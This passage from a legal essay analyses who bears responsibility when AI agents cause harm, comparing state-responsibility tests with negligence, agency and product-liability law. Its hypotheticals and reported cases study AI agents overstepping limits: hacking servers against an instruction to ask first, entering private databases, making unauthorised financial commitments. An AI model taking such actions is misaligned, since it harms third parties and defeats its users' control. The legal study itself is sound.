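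More detailed rules also have a problem, since a firm could follow a checklist and ignore a danger it left out. Outside guidance can make a flexible standard more specific without that disadvantage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published due diligence guidance with practical examples for companies that develop or use AI. NOVA BHRE's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* says that the guidance builds on a six-step process for responsible business conduct and is useful for companies anywhere in the AI supply chain.

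This kind of corporate due diligence is a procedure for finding and dealing with risks, and it does not determine who pays when something goes wrong. A court could treat a company's failure to follow the procedure as evidence of carelessness, but it would still have to ask whether the company had done enough about the particular risk. The climate opinion similarly treats international standards as one factor in judging a state's conduct.

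Vagueness matters least in cases like Corfu, where a party knew of a specific danger and could easily have given a warning. The bookkeeping firm that ignored Wednesday's email could hardly argue that the standard was too vague for it to know it should read its email. Vagueness is a more serious objection for the developer of a general-purpose model, because the developer has thousands of possible dangers to test for and no obvious point at which it has tested enough.

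### What the victim can recover

A due diligence claim concerns only the defendant's own omission, so the victim may receive very little, as the Bosnian judgment shows. If courts applied that judgment's test of causation to AI agents, the supplier would have to prove that the break-in would not have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care.

But victims of a failure to prevent harm sometimes receive compensation. Albania paid for the damage to the British ships, and Britain paid for the losses that the *Alabama* caused. The causal link was stronger in these cases than in the Bosnian one. The British ships would almost certainly have stopped if Albania had warned them, and the *Alabama* could not have sunk anything if Britain had kept it in port. Nobody could say with the same confidence that the Bosnian Serb army would have spared its prisoners if Belgrade had objected.

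Software may often make causation easier to prove. If the firm had blocked all logins outside the approved store, the agent could not have used the password, and a technician can show this by rerunning the job with the block in place. The firm would then owe the supplier the whole cost of restoring its records. The case against the developer is harder. Nobody can be sure that another month of testing would have found the problem, or that further training would have removed it, so the supplier might prove that the developer was careless and still recover nothing from it.

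Courts can soften the requirement. When the International Court ordered Uganda to compensate the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2022, it required Uganda to show that particular injuries in Ituri, a district it had occupied, did *not* result from its failures. The Commission has also begun a study of compensation for wrongful acts. In *Statement on the First Report on Compensation*, Oyarzábal (2026) calls the study's first report a solid foundation.

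Due diligence has a more basic limit, even if causation is easy to prove. If the developer, the firm and the client all took reasonable care and the agent still found an unexpected way into the portal, none of them breached a duty. The supplier then bears the whole loss, although it had no part in the decision to use the agent. Role-based attribution would make the firm pay, which is the main practical reason for a victim to prefer it.

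### Chircop's proposal to merge the two

In *A Due Diligence Standard of Attribution in Cyberspace* (2018), Luke Chircop proposes that if private hackers attack another country from a state's territory, and the state failed to exercise due diligence to prevent it, the attack itself should count as the state's act. The proposal responds to the difficulty of proving links between governments and the hackers they use. It is usually easier to show that a government was warned about the hackers and did nothing to stop them.

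Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, gives such ideas a broader theoretical basis. He accepts that lawyers conventionally place due diligence among the primary rules, but argues that the International Law Commission created several secondary rules by extrapolating from primary ones and could have done the same with due diligence. The early history gives him some support. Roberto Ago discussed the protection of foreigners at length in his 1972 report on the conduct of private individuals, and the Commission kept returning to due diligence for decades. It eventually left the standard out of the Articles on State Responsibility because the care a state owes varies with the obligation.

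Most lawyers separate due diligence from attribution because a careless government has done something different from an aggressive one. If a state's police ignore a warning about hackers who then attack a foreign power grid, the state has neglected its duty, but Chircop's test would attribute the attack to it. The victim would then have a stronger claim to retaliate against that state, which is the danger Mačák sees in looser tests of control. The International Court kept the two questions separate in both the Tehran and Bosnian cases, which it would have had no reason to do if failing to prevent an act were enough to attribute it. Oyarzábal reports that most states, in their submissions on the climate opinion, associated due diligence with primary obligations.

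An older case shows that breaching a separate duty can still lead to payment. In 1918 a dismissed worker shot Byron Janes, the American superintendent of a mine in Mexico, in front of many witnesses, and the Mexican authorities made little effort to catch him. Some earlier lawyers and tribunals had treated a state that let a killer escape as if it had become his accomplice. In 1925 a claims commission rejected that theory and held Mexico responsible only for failing to pursue the killer. It awarded the family $12,000 for the harm this failure had done them, including the grief and indignation it caused. The same approach could let the supplier recover something from a firm that ignored its complaint after the break-in, such as the cost of the extra days the supplier spent looking for the intruder.

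If courts applied Chircop's proposal to companies, the careless bookkeeping firm would count as having broken into the portal itself. The supplier would no longer have to prove that better precautions would have kept the agent out, which would help it most against the developer. But a developer that had run too few tests and had never heard of the supplier would have the same legal position as someone who ordered the intrusion. If the client had been careless too, all three would count as having broken in. The firm would owe about the same amount as before, because the missing block on logins already connects its carelessness to the whole loss.

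## The case for using private law instead

The supplier in the bookkeeping example would normally sue in a national court, under the ordinary private-law rules on employers, contractors, negligence and defective products. A sceptic can argue that these rules leave little need for international law, and that tests designed for governments and militias suit companies poorly.

### Why the rules for states may not transfer

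The Articles on State Responsibility presuppose obligations that states owe one another, and companies owe almost none of these. If a court attributed the break-in to the software firm, it would have to look for the breach in national law, perhaps in a statute on computer misuse. National law already has its own attribution rules, which are suited to the duties it imposes. Computer misuse offences usually require intent, for example, and proving that the firm controlled the agent would not prove intent. A court that also applied the attribution rules in the Articles might reach conflicting answers on whether the break-in was the firm's conduct.

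The tests also reflect the legal equality of states. No state has to appear before an international court without its consent, and no parliament can legislate for all states. A state that believes another has attacked it may therefore respond on its own, which is why Mačák worries about false accusations. A supplier that sues a software firm cannot retaliate in this way. A judge can order the firm to hand over its records and pay damages, and a parliament can require such firms to carry insurance. One of the main reasons for a demanding test of control, the risk of retaliation after a false accusation, therefore doesn't apply in private law.

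The law of state responsibility also rarely compensates individuals. Only states can sue before the International Court of Justice, so an injured person depends on a government that may settle or drop the claim. The victims' families received no money from the Srebrenica judgment. The family of Byron Janes did win an award, but only because Mexico and the United States had set up a commission for such claims. Human rights courts regularly award compensation to individuals, though only against states.

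All this is a strong case against moving the whole system into company law, but a weaker one against taking one question from that system, such as whether a firm organised its agent's work, and attaching it to a duty the firm already owes. Whether this is worth doing depends on how well national law works without it.

### Principals and employers

*Agency law* covers people who act for others, such as a broker (the agent) who signs a contract for a client (the principal). The standard American summary, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, describes a relationship by consent in which the agent can change the principal's legal position, "subject to the principal's right of control". Having that right is enough, even if the principal never uses it. The International Court of Justice applied a stricter test when it found that the United States' unused power over the contras did not amount to effective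 control.

Software cannot consent to anything, so agency law does not cover it directly. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports the discussions of a working group of more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and companies. The group briefly considered whether agency rules could make a deployer responsible for actions it had authorised, then gave priority to contract and tort, the law of civil wrongs.

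Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also think that courts should not apply agency law to software as if it were a person. They treat it instead as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and ask engineers to build to it. They would rely heavily on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. A shop's API can refuse an agent's order for a thousand pizzas, and Desai and Riedl consider such limits arguably stronger than the law's control over a human agent. They also find that current alignment training leaves out two of agency law's central concerns, loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they would add them. Better explanations of what an agent is doing would let users stop an action beforehand or correct it afterwards.

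These measures would prevent some harm, but they might not have stopped the break-in. The supplier's portal accepted the password because it was genuine. An agent loyal to the client might also be more willing to use it, since that loyalty doesn't require concern for the client's suppliers. If prevention fails, somebody still has to decide who pays for the harm.

*Vicarious liability* looks more promising for the supplier. It makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. American courts decide who counts as an employee largely by asking whether the principal controls how the work is done as well as what the work is. The bookkeeping firm chose the agent's tools and wrote its standing instructions, so it would easily meet that test if the agent were human.

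Under English law, the claim fails earlier. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in its July 2026 statement that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI tool does. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, the doctrine makes one person answer for another person who is also liable, and an AI tool is not a person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a clerk who misuses an agent. But a court could not adopt Diamantis's idea of treating a company's AI as its employee without changing English law.

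The Taskforce did recognise one route to liability that resembles role-based attribution. Some duties are *non-delegable*, so a party cannot escape them by giving the work to somebody else. Employers owe their staff a safe system of work, and hospitals owe their patients safe treatment. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* repeats the Taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic AI. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The bookkeeping firm probably owes its client's suppliers no duty of this kind.

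### An open-ended command as a contract for work

If a principal specifies only the result and leaves the methods to the person doing the work, that person is usually an *independent contractor*, and the principal is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. *Acting with AI*, a June 2026 paper by Yiheng Yao of Stanford, argues that most open-ended commands to AI agents likewise specify only the result and leave the methods to the agent.

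Its main example comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

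Heyneman chose the goal and left the methods to the agent. Yao concludes that the user should not automatically be responsible for risky methods the agent chose itself. Responsibility should go to the developer or deployer who built an agent that could make the commitment without a spending cap or a request for approval. A user who knowingly let the agent make payments freely could still bear part of the blame. Switching on an autonomous mode after a specific warning could also count against the user, but it would not authorize every legally serious act that followed.

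The paper treats two other situations differently. Someone who controls software step by step is using a tool, and the ordinary rules on defective products apply. At the other extreme, an agent may replace the user's objective with another, as when a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm. Yao compares this to a *frolic*, the old term for an employee leaving the job to pursue personal business, which ends the employer's liability. The user is then not liable for the drift, and the developer is liable for the defective design. To choose between the categories, a court would check whether a chain of subgoals and tool calls connects the harmful step to what the user asked for.

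The bookkeeping example has such a chain, because the agent logged in to the portal to pay the invoice. The client would therefore be in the same position as a person who hires a contractor, and the supplier would claim against the firm or the developer.

The comparison explains quite well why the client should not pay, but less well why somebody else should. If a builder carelessly damages a neighbour's wall, the neighbour can sue the builder even if the homeowner is not liable. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so if the client is not liable, the injured person has no remedy unless somebody else is. Yao compares the developer to someone who equips a contractor with dangerous tools and sets no limits on their use, but that person's liability comes from negligence or product liability, which have their own requirements, rather than from the contractor rule. The paper also often refers to "the developer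 or deployer" together, although in the bookkeeping example they are different companies with very different knowledge of the job.

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard to define what these companies owe. An agent would have to describe any irreversible or legally serious step and get approval for it, show how uncertain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a record. This standard has the advantage that judges could check a product for these features without assessing the model itself. But a firm could satisfy the approval requirement by asking so often that nobody reads the requests.

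### Negligence and the limits of foresight

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a kind of loss the defendant could have foreseen. IMDA's working group applied these elements to a hypothetical case similar to the break-in at the supplier's portal.

Alice uses a personal assistant agent made by Company Y. She keeps her card details in a document with a cloud provider, Z, and tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step. One night she asks it to book a popular class when booking opens at midnight, but Z's service is down for maintenance. The agent writes in its reasoning that hacking is a high-impact action, but also that Alice is asleep and the class may soon be full. It hacks into Z's servers, which causes more downtime and exposes other customers' documents. Some of those customers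 lose money to identity thieves.

The group determined what care each party should have taken from what that party controlled. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and could have disclosed how reliably it asks for confirmation. Y could have tested the finished agent for unsafe behaviour and added features for human oversight. The company that supplied the browser tool bore less responsibility because its tool carried out every click correctly. Alice had to meet only the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and the group doubted that anyone could expect her to watch an assistant constantly. The group even asked whether Z should have guarded against agents, for instance with tests that tell people from software. A court might similarly ask why the supplier's portal accepted an old password with no second check.

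In negligence, control determines which precautions the defendant could have taken, whereas under the effective control test for attribution it connects the defendant with the harmful act. Several parties can therefore be negligent even if none of them directed the agent.

It does not settle whether they owed Z a duty. Y may have been best placed to prevent the hacking, but its relationship with Z could still be too distant, because a duty to Z looks much like a duty to everyone on the internet. Claims against model developers face a similar problem in English law. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks developers are unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses of a general-purpose model. The maker of a narrow tool for reading medical scans is more likely to be liable if it should have known that the tool would make errors radiologists could not easily spot. A developer might also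 be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it releases a model without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm its misuse could cause. The Taskforce expects such cases to be rare, particularly for general-purpose systems.

Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce also cautions in the same statement that courts may find it hard to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops. These points are compatible because users who do less have less to be blamed for, but their inactivity does not prove that the developer did anything wrong.

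Foresight is the other main obstacle. Courts generally require that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, but not the exact way it came about. In IMDA's example, a trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company that deployed it may not have imagined the theft, but it could foresee financial loss from bad trading, and that may be enough. Type and manner can be hard to tell apart. Some members of the group thought that hacking was too extreme a step from booking a class to be foreseeable, while others replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably and that a company which gives one more freedom accepts the risk. Events have strengthened the second view. AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, so a firm that deploys one now will have difficulty calling such a break-in unforeseeable.

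English law usually requires proof that the harm would not have happened without a party's breach, but it can relax this requirement when several careless parties contribute to the same harm. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce saw no reason in principle to exclude AI from this exception. A victim who was also careless can lose part of the damages. But the group in Singapore thought it possible that everyone around Alice had taken reasonable care, in which case Z would recover nothing in negligence, the same gap that due diligence leaves.

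### Whose contract is it?

Both the Taskforce and the Singapore group expect companies to settle most of these questions by contract. For example, a company whose staff review its agent's purchases once a week could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within seven days. But the weaker party usually gets the worse terms. Y's terms of use make Alice responsible for everything the agent does, and IMDA's group feared that every company in the chain would disclaim liability, leaving it with the consumer. Z, the victim, had no say in the agreement between Y and Alice and could not use it to claim compensation.

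A separate problem is whether an AI agent's promise binds anyone. The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute what an automated system does. If they have not, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected.

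The guide attributes an action to the person with the strongest link to it. The relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operation, who benefited, the nature of the contract, and the usual practice in the trade. Control is only one of these factors, and the person need not have known about the particular action. The Model Law also separates attribution from liability, much as the Articles on State Responsibility separate attribution from breach.

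Article 7 would probably attribute the sponsorship agreement to Heyneman. This is compatible with Yao's rule, because Article 7 addresses whether the businessman has a contract and with whom, while Yao's rule concerns who should finally bear the loss. Heyneman could be bound to the businessman and still have a claim against the company that sold him the agent, and the Model Law does not affect such claims.

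An optional Article 8 would soften the result by stopping the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Singapore's courts considered a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where a fault in a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the trading software, found that he had not known of any mistake, and let the trades stand. A dissenting judge asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. Article 8 is closer to the dissent, and it suits AI agents better than the majority's test because their programmers do not decide in advance how the agents will react to each offer.

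However, the Model Law would not help the supplier, because it covers actions that form or perform contracts, and the damage to the supplier's records falls under tort law.

### Defective products

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay without proof that it was careless. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends these rules to software, including AI.

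The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, while the old rules continued to apply only to products from before that date, so neither seemed to cover a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

This law defines control unusually broadly. A product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer can supply software updates, or if it authorises someone else to add a component or modify the product. Normally a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that can update an agent can therefore remain responsible for it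 after the sale, even if it never supplies an update.

The bookkeeping firm would be the manufacturer of the agent. The model's developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component that the firm integrated. A component can be a digital service that the product needs to work, so the term may cover a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer has a defence if the defect lies in the firm's design of the agent or in the instructions the firm gave the developer. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself.

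The Directive would not help the supplier, which is a company whose business records the agent corrupted. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The identity theft victims in Alice's case would also have trouble, because the agent leaked their data without destroying or corrupting it. A family whose photographs an agent deletes would have a much better claim, and no contract term could exclude it.

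Even for losses the Directive covers, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. Makers of unpredictable agents will no doubt rely on it, but it should not succeed for a fault like the stray password, which a simple test with a simulated mailbox could have revealed.

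In England the family would probably have no claim under the equivalent statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987. According to A&O Shearman, the Act generally covers AI only as part of a physical product such as a car. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's more general conclusion that victims have remedies without special AI legislation, but the remedy here is weak. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, announced in July 2025 that it would look at pure software. Singapore's product rules do not cover losses from AI either.

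IMDA's group, which included members from OpenAI, Google and Meta, disagreed about whether Singapore should go further and adopt strict liability. Victims would then avoid arguing over which company in the chain was at fault, since one company could pay first and recover shares from the others. Some members compared an agent's unexpected conduct with *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which a landowner had to pay after water from his reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Others did not accept that an AI agent is dangerous in that sense, and worried that strict liability would allow unlimited claims and treat careful companies like careless ones. Possible compromises included capping damages and applying strict liability only to high-risk uses.

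### What the international tests could still add

Private law turns out to ask many of the questions that international courts ask, though it attaches different consequences to the answers.

| International test | Nearest rule in private law | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control | Responsibility for what one orders, with the contractor rule for methods left to others | A human contractor can pay the victim, but an AI agent cannot |
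| Overall control | The employer's control over how work gets done | The employer's rule applies to a single worker, without an organised group |
| Role-based attribution | Vicarious liability and non-delegable duties | English vicarious liability needs a wrongdoer who is a legal person |
| Due diligence | Negligence | A negligence claimant must prove damage and a duty owed to it |

This overlap supports the sceptics, because a judge with long experience of employers and contractors has no obvious need for case law about the contras. But it also means that courts applying private law must still answer hard questions about control, and their answers depend on the country. Deleting the same photographs could lead to compensation in Paris but not in London or Singapore. International tests would in theory be uniform, although no court applies them to companies, so the practical way to make the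 rules uniform is through texts such as the Model Law and the Directive.

Private law is also little help when the agent belongs to a foreign government. If a tax ministry's agent breaks into another state's server, foreign state immunity will often require a national court to dismiss a claim over the ministry's official acts. The injured state can still rely on the Articles on State Responsibility, which rules about contractors or defective products do not replace.

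For companies, the most useful idea to borrow is that one party's act can count as another's even if the actor could never be liable. A state is responsible for a soldier's shooting even if no court has held the soldier liable. English vicarious liability doesn't work this way, so it fails for software, which cannot itself be liable. Legislation can fill this gap by attributing a system's actions to a person without treating the system as a person, as Article 7 of the Model Law does. A statute could do the same for damage to outsiders.

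Such a statute would have to identify the right person, and the Model Law's five factors may not do so. In the bookkeeping example, the firm deployed the agent and set its limits, but the client set it to work and benefited from the payment. The *Tadić* distinction between supporting an activity and helping to organise it is more useful here, and it points to the firm. A legislature could write this distinction into a statute in a sentence or two without adopting the rest of the law of state responsibility.

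## Applying the tests when several parties share control

The bookkeeping firm configured its agent, wrote the instructions and charged for the work, so it was responsible under most of the tests that assigned responsibility to anyone. Control is often more evenly divided. In a second example, the developer and the user do more, and a single fact can change the result.

### A purchasing agent in a private database

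Company A trains a model and runs it on its own servers, and customers pay for the answers to requests they send online. Company B builds a purchasing agent on A's model. It gives the agent a browser, writes its standing instructions and sells the service to manufacturers. Company C, which makes garden pumps, asks the agent for 5,000 electric motors at the lowest price by Friday.

The agent collects public quotes. On one supplier's website, the address of a price page ends in a customer number. The agent changes the number and reaches a private database of each customer's discounts. It then runs thousands of queries to find the best discount, and the database crashes. The supplier cannot take orders for two days and loses €400,000. Nobody at A, B or C knew about this. B had tested the agent on imitation websites and had never seen it enter a private system.

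Three variations each change one fact. In the first, C's buyer orders the entry, telling the agent, "The real prices are in their customer database. Get in and look." In the second, B ignores warnings. The agent originally asked the buyer for approval before opening anything that was not public. After two other suppliers complained that the agent was probing their systems, B removed the approval step because customers found it slow. In the third, A publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training, which anyone can use to run a copy. B then runs the model on its own servers, and A cannot stop the agent.

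The table applies the international tests by analogy, on the assumption that national law makes the intrusion a wrong against the supplier. The remaining question is who is responsible for it.

| Test | Developer A | Deployer B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective control | No, with or without released weights | No, even after it removed the approval step | Only if it ordered the entry |
| Overall control | No | Yes, if a court drops the requirement of an organised group | Only if it ordered the entry |
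| Role-based attribution | No | Yes, even if C ordered the entry | No, even if it ordered the entry |
| Due diligence | Only if it tested carelessly or ignored reports it could act on | Doubtful on the original facts, yes after the two warnings | No, unless it had reason to expect an intrusion |
| Negligence (English law) | Unlikely | Possible after the warnings, if B owed the supplier a duty | Unlikely, though ordering the entry would be C's own wrong |

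On the original facts, no company had effective control of the intrusion. C set the goal, B supplied the browser and A's model generated the steps, but none of the companies ordered the entry or ran the operation. Their contributions should not be added together, even though between them they determined almost everything the agent did, because the companies had no common plan. If a court combined their control, it would hold companies responsible for decisions they did not know about, including C for engineering choices and A for a deadline.

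B's removal of the approval step was plainly careless, yet it makes attribution under the effective control test less likely. With the step in place, C's buyer would have seen a request to open the supplier's customer records, and clicking "yes" would have made the entry C's act. Without it, no human decided anything about the database. Due diligence leads to the opposite result, because B had received two specific warnings and had already built a safeguard, and keeping it would have led only to some complaints about speed. The supplier would have difficulty proving causation, because a buyer who approved every request without reading it would have approved this one too. A negligence claim would also be harder because the warnings came from other suppliers, so they prove that B knew of the danger but not that B had any particular relationship with this supplier.

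B is still responsible under overall control and role-based attribution even if C ordered the entry, because B gave the agent its job and its browser. This may seem unfair, but the same reasoning applies to states. If a stranger bribes a police officer to search a rival's house, the officer's state is responsible for the search because the officer used powers that the state gave him.

B's best reply relies on Article 6 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which covers an organ that one state lends to another. The borrowing state is responsible for what the organ does on its behalf, but the International Law Commission's commentary requires the organ to be under that state's exclusive direction and control. During the week that C borrowed the agent, B's standing instructions and software still governed it. B would have a better case against a customer that installed the agent on its own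 servers and rewrote the instructions.

Under role-based attribution, the agent's conduct is not attributed to C, even if C ordered the wrongful act, because C gave the agent a task rather than a role. This gap is harmless in the law of state responsibility, where the grounds of attribution are independent and the supplier could hold C responsible under the rule on instructions. A legislature that enacted a role-based rule for AI agents would also need a rule for users who order the harmful act.

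Releasing the weights changes nothing for A under the attribution tests as international courts have applied them. But the release matters if the power to halt an agent is a form of effective control, as *Treaty-Following AI* argues for states. On that view, A controls the purchasing agent while serving the model, but not once B can run a copy. A developer could then reduce its exposure by making its model impossible to recall. Due diligence partly counteracts this incentive by requiring more care before an irreversible release. After the release, A could do little more than issue a public warning in response to the two suppliers' complaints.

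### Helping, directing and sharing

If C is responsible because it ordered the entry, and B because of the agent's role, the supplier can sue both for the same loss. The Articles on State Responsibility have rules for cases where several states are responsible, and three of these rules could guide a court or legislature dealing with companies.

*Article 16* makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful had it acted itself. For example, a government might let a neighbouring state use its airfield for an illegal bombing raid. The help need not be essential to the raid, but it must contribute significantly. The government is then responsible for its assistance and the harm that assistance contributed to, and the neighbouring state is responsible for the raid itself.

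The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the Commission's commentary adds that the state must have helped *in order to* facilitate the wrongful act. Suppose that suppliers had sent A enough detail to identify B's account, and A had kept serving the model because B was a good customer. A would have known enough to satisfy the text, but it would avoid responsibility under the commentary because it wanted B's fees and did not care whether anyone got into a database. Most commercial suppliers would avoid responsibility for the same reason, so a legislature that borrowed this rule would do better to require only knowledge.

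Article 16 also presupposes that some other state has committed a wrong. If nobody is responsible for the intrusion under the effective control test, A and B are not responsible for assisting it either, because the agent is not a legal person and cannot itself commit a wrong.

*Article 17* goes further and makes a state responsible for the wrongful act itself if it knowingly "directs and controls" another state in committing it. This requires both direction and control, whereas Article 8, on private persons, requires only one of them. The Commission explains that control in Article 17 means domination over the wrongful conduct, not oversight or influence. In the *Robert E. Brown* award of 1923, Britain's supervisory rights over the South African Republic did not make it responsible for the Republic's treatment of an American mining prospector. A's terms of use, which might forbid hacking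 and let A suspend B, are similar oversight. A customer would come much closer to domination if it was so powerful that it dictated B's design and demanded that B remove the approval step so that the agent could enter private databases.

Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may hold each of them responsible but may not recover more than its loss. Nauru, a Pacific island that Australia, New Zealand and Britain had administered together, sued Australia alone over damage from phosphate mining. Australia objected that the International Court of Justice could not judge its conduct without also judging the two absent states. In 1992 the Court allowed the case to continue, but left open whether Australia would owe all of the compensation or only part. The parties settled in 1993, before the Court decided that question. Australia agreed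 to pay A$107 million, and Britain and New Zealand later contributed A$12 million each. They negotiated those shares, since Article 47 preserves any right to claim a contribution from the other states but does not create one or set its size.

States can also cause the same damage through separate wrongs. The Commission gives the example of several states that each discharge pollutants into one river, and treats the Corfu Channel case as another. Albania's failure to warn the British ships was its own wrong, and nobody suggested that Albania should pay less because another state had probably laid the mines. In its 2022 judgment on Uganda's compensation to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Court said that sometimes one of several actors must make full reparation and sometimes responsibility for the injury should be divided among them, but it gave no general formula for choosing between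 the two.

That choice could matter more to the supplier than attribution does. Suppose a court considers C 70 per cent to blame and B 30 per cent, so that between themselves C should pay €280,000 and B €120,000. If C is insolvent, its €280,000 share falls on B if B owes the supplier the full loss, and on the supplier if B owes only its own share.

National rules on this differ. California now bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still rely on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, so B can still argue that C was mostly to blame. Experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect victims to sue several companies over a single incident and the companies to claim against one another, as a shop that has compensated a customer for a faulty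 product may claim against the manufacturer.

### How companies divide control in practice

Parties other than the developer, deployer and user may also share control of an AI agent. Meta reported in 2026 that a model it had trained had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. According to the Independent Tribune, Meta said that Irregular, an independent company that runs such tests for it, had misconfigured the test and inadvertently given the model internet access, which let it reach the other company's computers.

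*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on agency law, identifies four groups that shape what an agent does. Trainers produce the weights, hosts add system instructions, application developers wrap the model in further prompts and tools, and users type requests. In the purchasing example, A is both trainer and host. If A releases the weights, B becomes the host, and B's influence grows as A's shrinks.

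These layers differ in force. The paper notes that a developer's prompts override a user's, for safety and security reasons. If B had written "never open a page that is not public", C's order to get into the database should have failed. This strengthens the case for treating B as the organiser of the agent's work. But a party can have the power to override instructions without using it. A's training and system instructions might prevail over everything B writes, yet contain nothing about motors or suppliers.

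The paper also shows how easily a user's legal position changes. Someone who asks an airline's own agent for a flight under $300 is the airline's customer, even though the agent seems to be serving him. An author who tells an imaginary literary agency's software to pitch a manuscript to hundreds of publishers is represented by the agency, not by its software. In the second case, the paper concludes that the company providing the service must take full responsibility for its AI agent's actions, because the software has no assets and cannot obey one person unconditionally. Applied to the purchasing agent, this conclusion would make B answerable to C, but it would not settle how much B could recover from A.

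Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, thinks that agency law overlooks the companies that design, build and market AI agents. She calls them "shadow principals" because they exert "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over agents that supposedly act for users. Her definition fits B most clearly, and would also cover A if A built and sold agents itself. She would adapt agency law to deal with these companies rather than abandon it.

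Any test with a threshold is difficult to apply to this kind of influence. A's training affects every purchase the agent makes, but may not decide any of them alone. If the threshold is control of an operation, A never meets it, however many operations its training affects. Lowering the threshold until A meets it would make A responsible for an enormous number of purchases it knows nothing about. A duty of care suits this influence better, because a court can ask whether A trained and tested the model properly without attributing each purchase to A.

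Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply two American doctrines to users and deployers who rely on AI agents. *Negligent selection* is carelessness in choosing an agent for a task, and *negligent supervision* is carelessness in monitoring it. C might be liable for picking a cheap purchasing agent with a known history of intrusions. If that agent then recruits another AI agent to search for prices, Gabison and Xian think supervision is the more natural basis for a claim, since no person selected the second agent. They also explain that many scholars would place liability on providers because users often cannot detect a defect, and may be unable to change how the agent works even if they do. Providers reply that they cannot anticipate what users will do with their products.

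A court could try to diagram all of these contributions. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes an *Operational Agency Graph*, which maps how people, companies and AI systems affected one another, and uses it to trace and apportion blame among developers, fine-tuners (who train an existing model further), deployers and users. In its opening example, which resembles the purchasing agent, a user asks an AI called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot sends out ScraperBots that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's request was too general to show knowledge of the copying, and the developer can say that it sold a general tool with many lawful uses.

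The causal graph for the purchasing agent would connect C to the agent through the goal and the deadline, B through the browser and the missing approval step, and A through the model. It would also include the supplier, whose website revealed other customers' discounts to anyone who changed a number. If any one of these contributions had been absent, the loss probably would not have occurred, so the graph alone cannot rank them.

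Mukherjee and Chang add three features of the AI system as evidence about the people behind it: goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, predictive processing for foresight, and safety architecture for the standard of care. Safety architecture is the most useful in the example because it can be traced directly to a decision that B made. If the agent had calculated that its queries might crash the database, that would also help to show that the danger was foreseeable. Goal-directedness is weaker evidence. The agent entered the database to get a low price, but C wanted only the low price, and the agent's persistence does not prove that anybody wanted the intrusion.

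The International Law Commission's warning that attribution is more than a causal link also applies to the graph, which cannot establish whether the intrusion was B's act. Once a court has decided who is responsible, the graph could help it divide the €400,000. It could also show which precautions each company might have taken. Its reliability depends on the quality of the companies' records.

### Workday and the rejected applicants

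American courts have begun to decide who is acting when a company's software does something for a customer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that screened applicants with Workday's software. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

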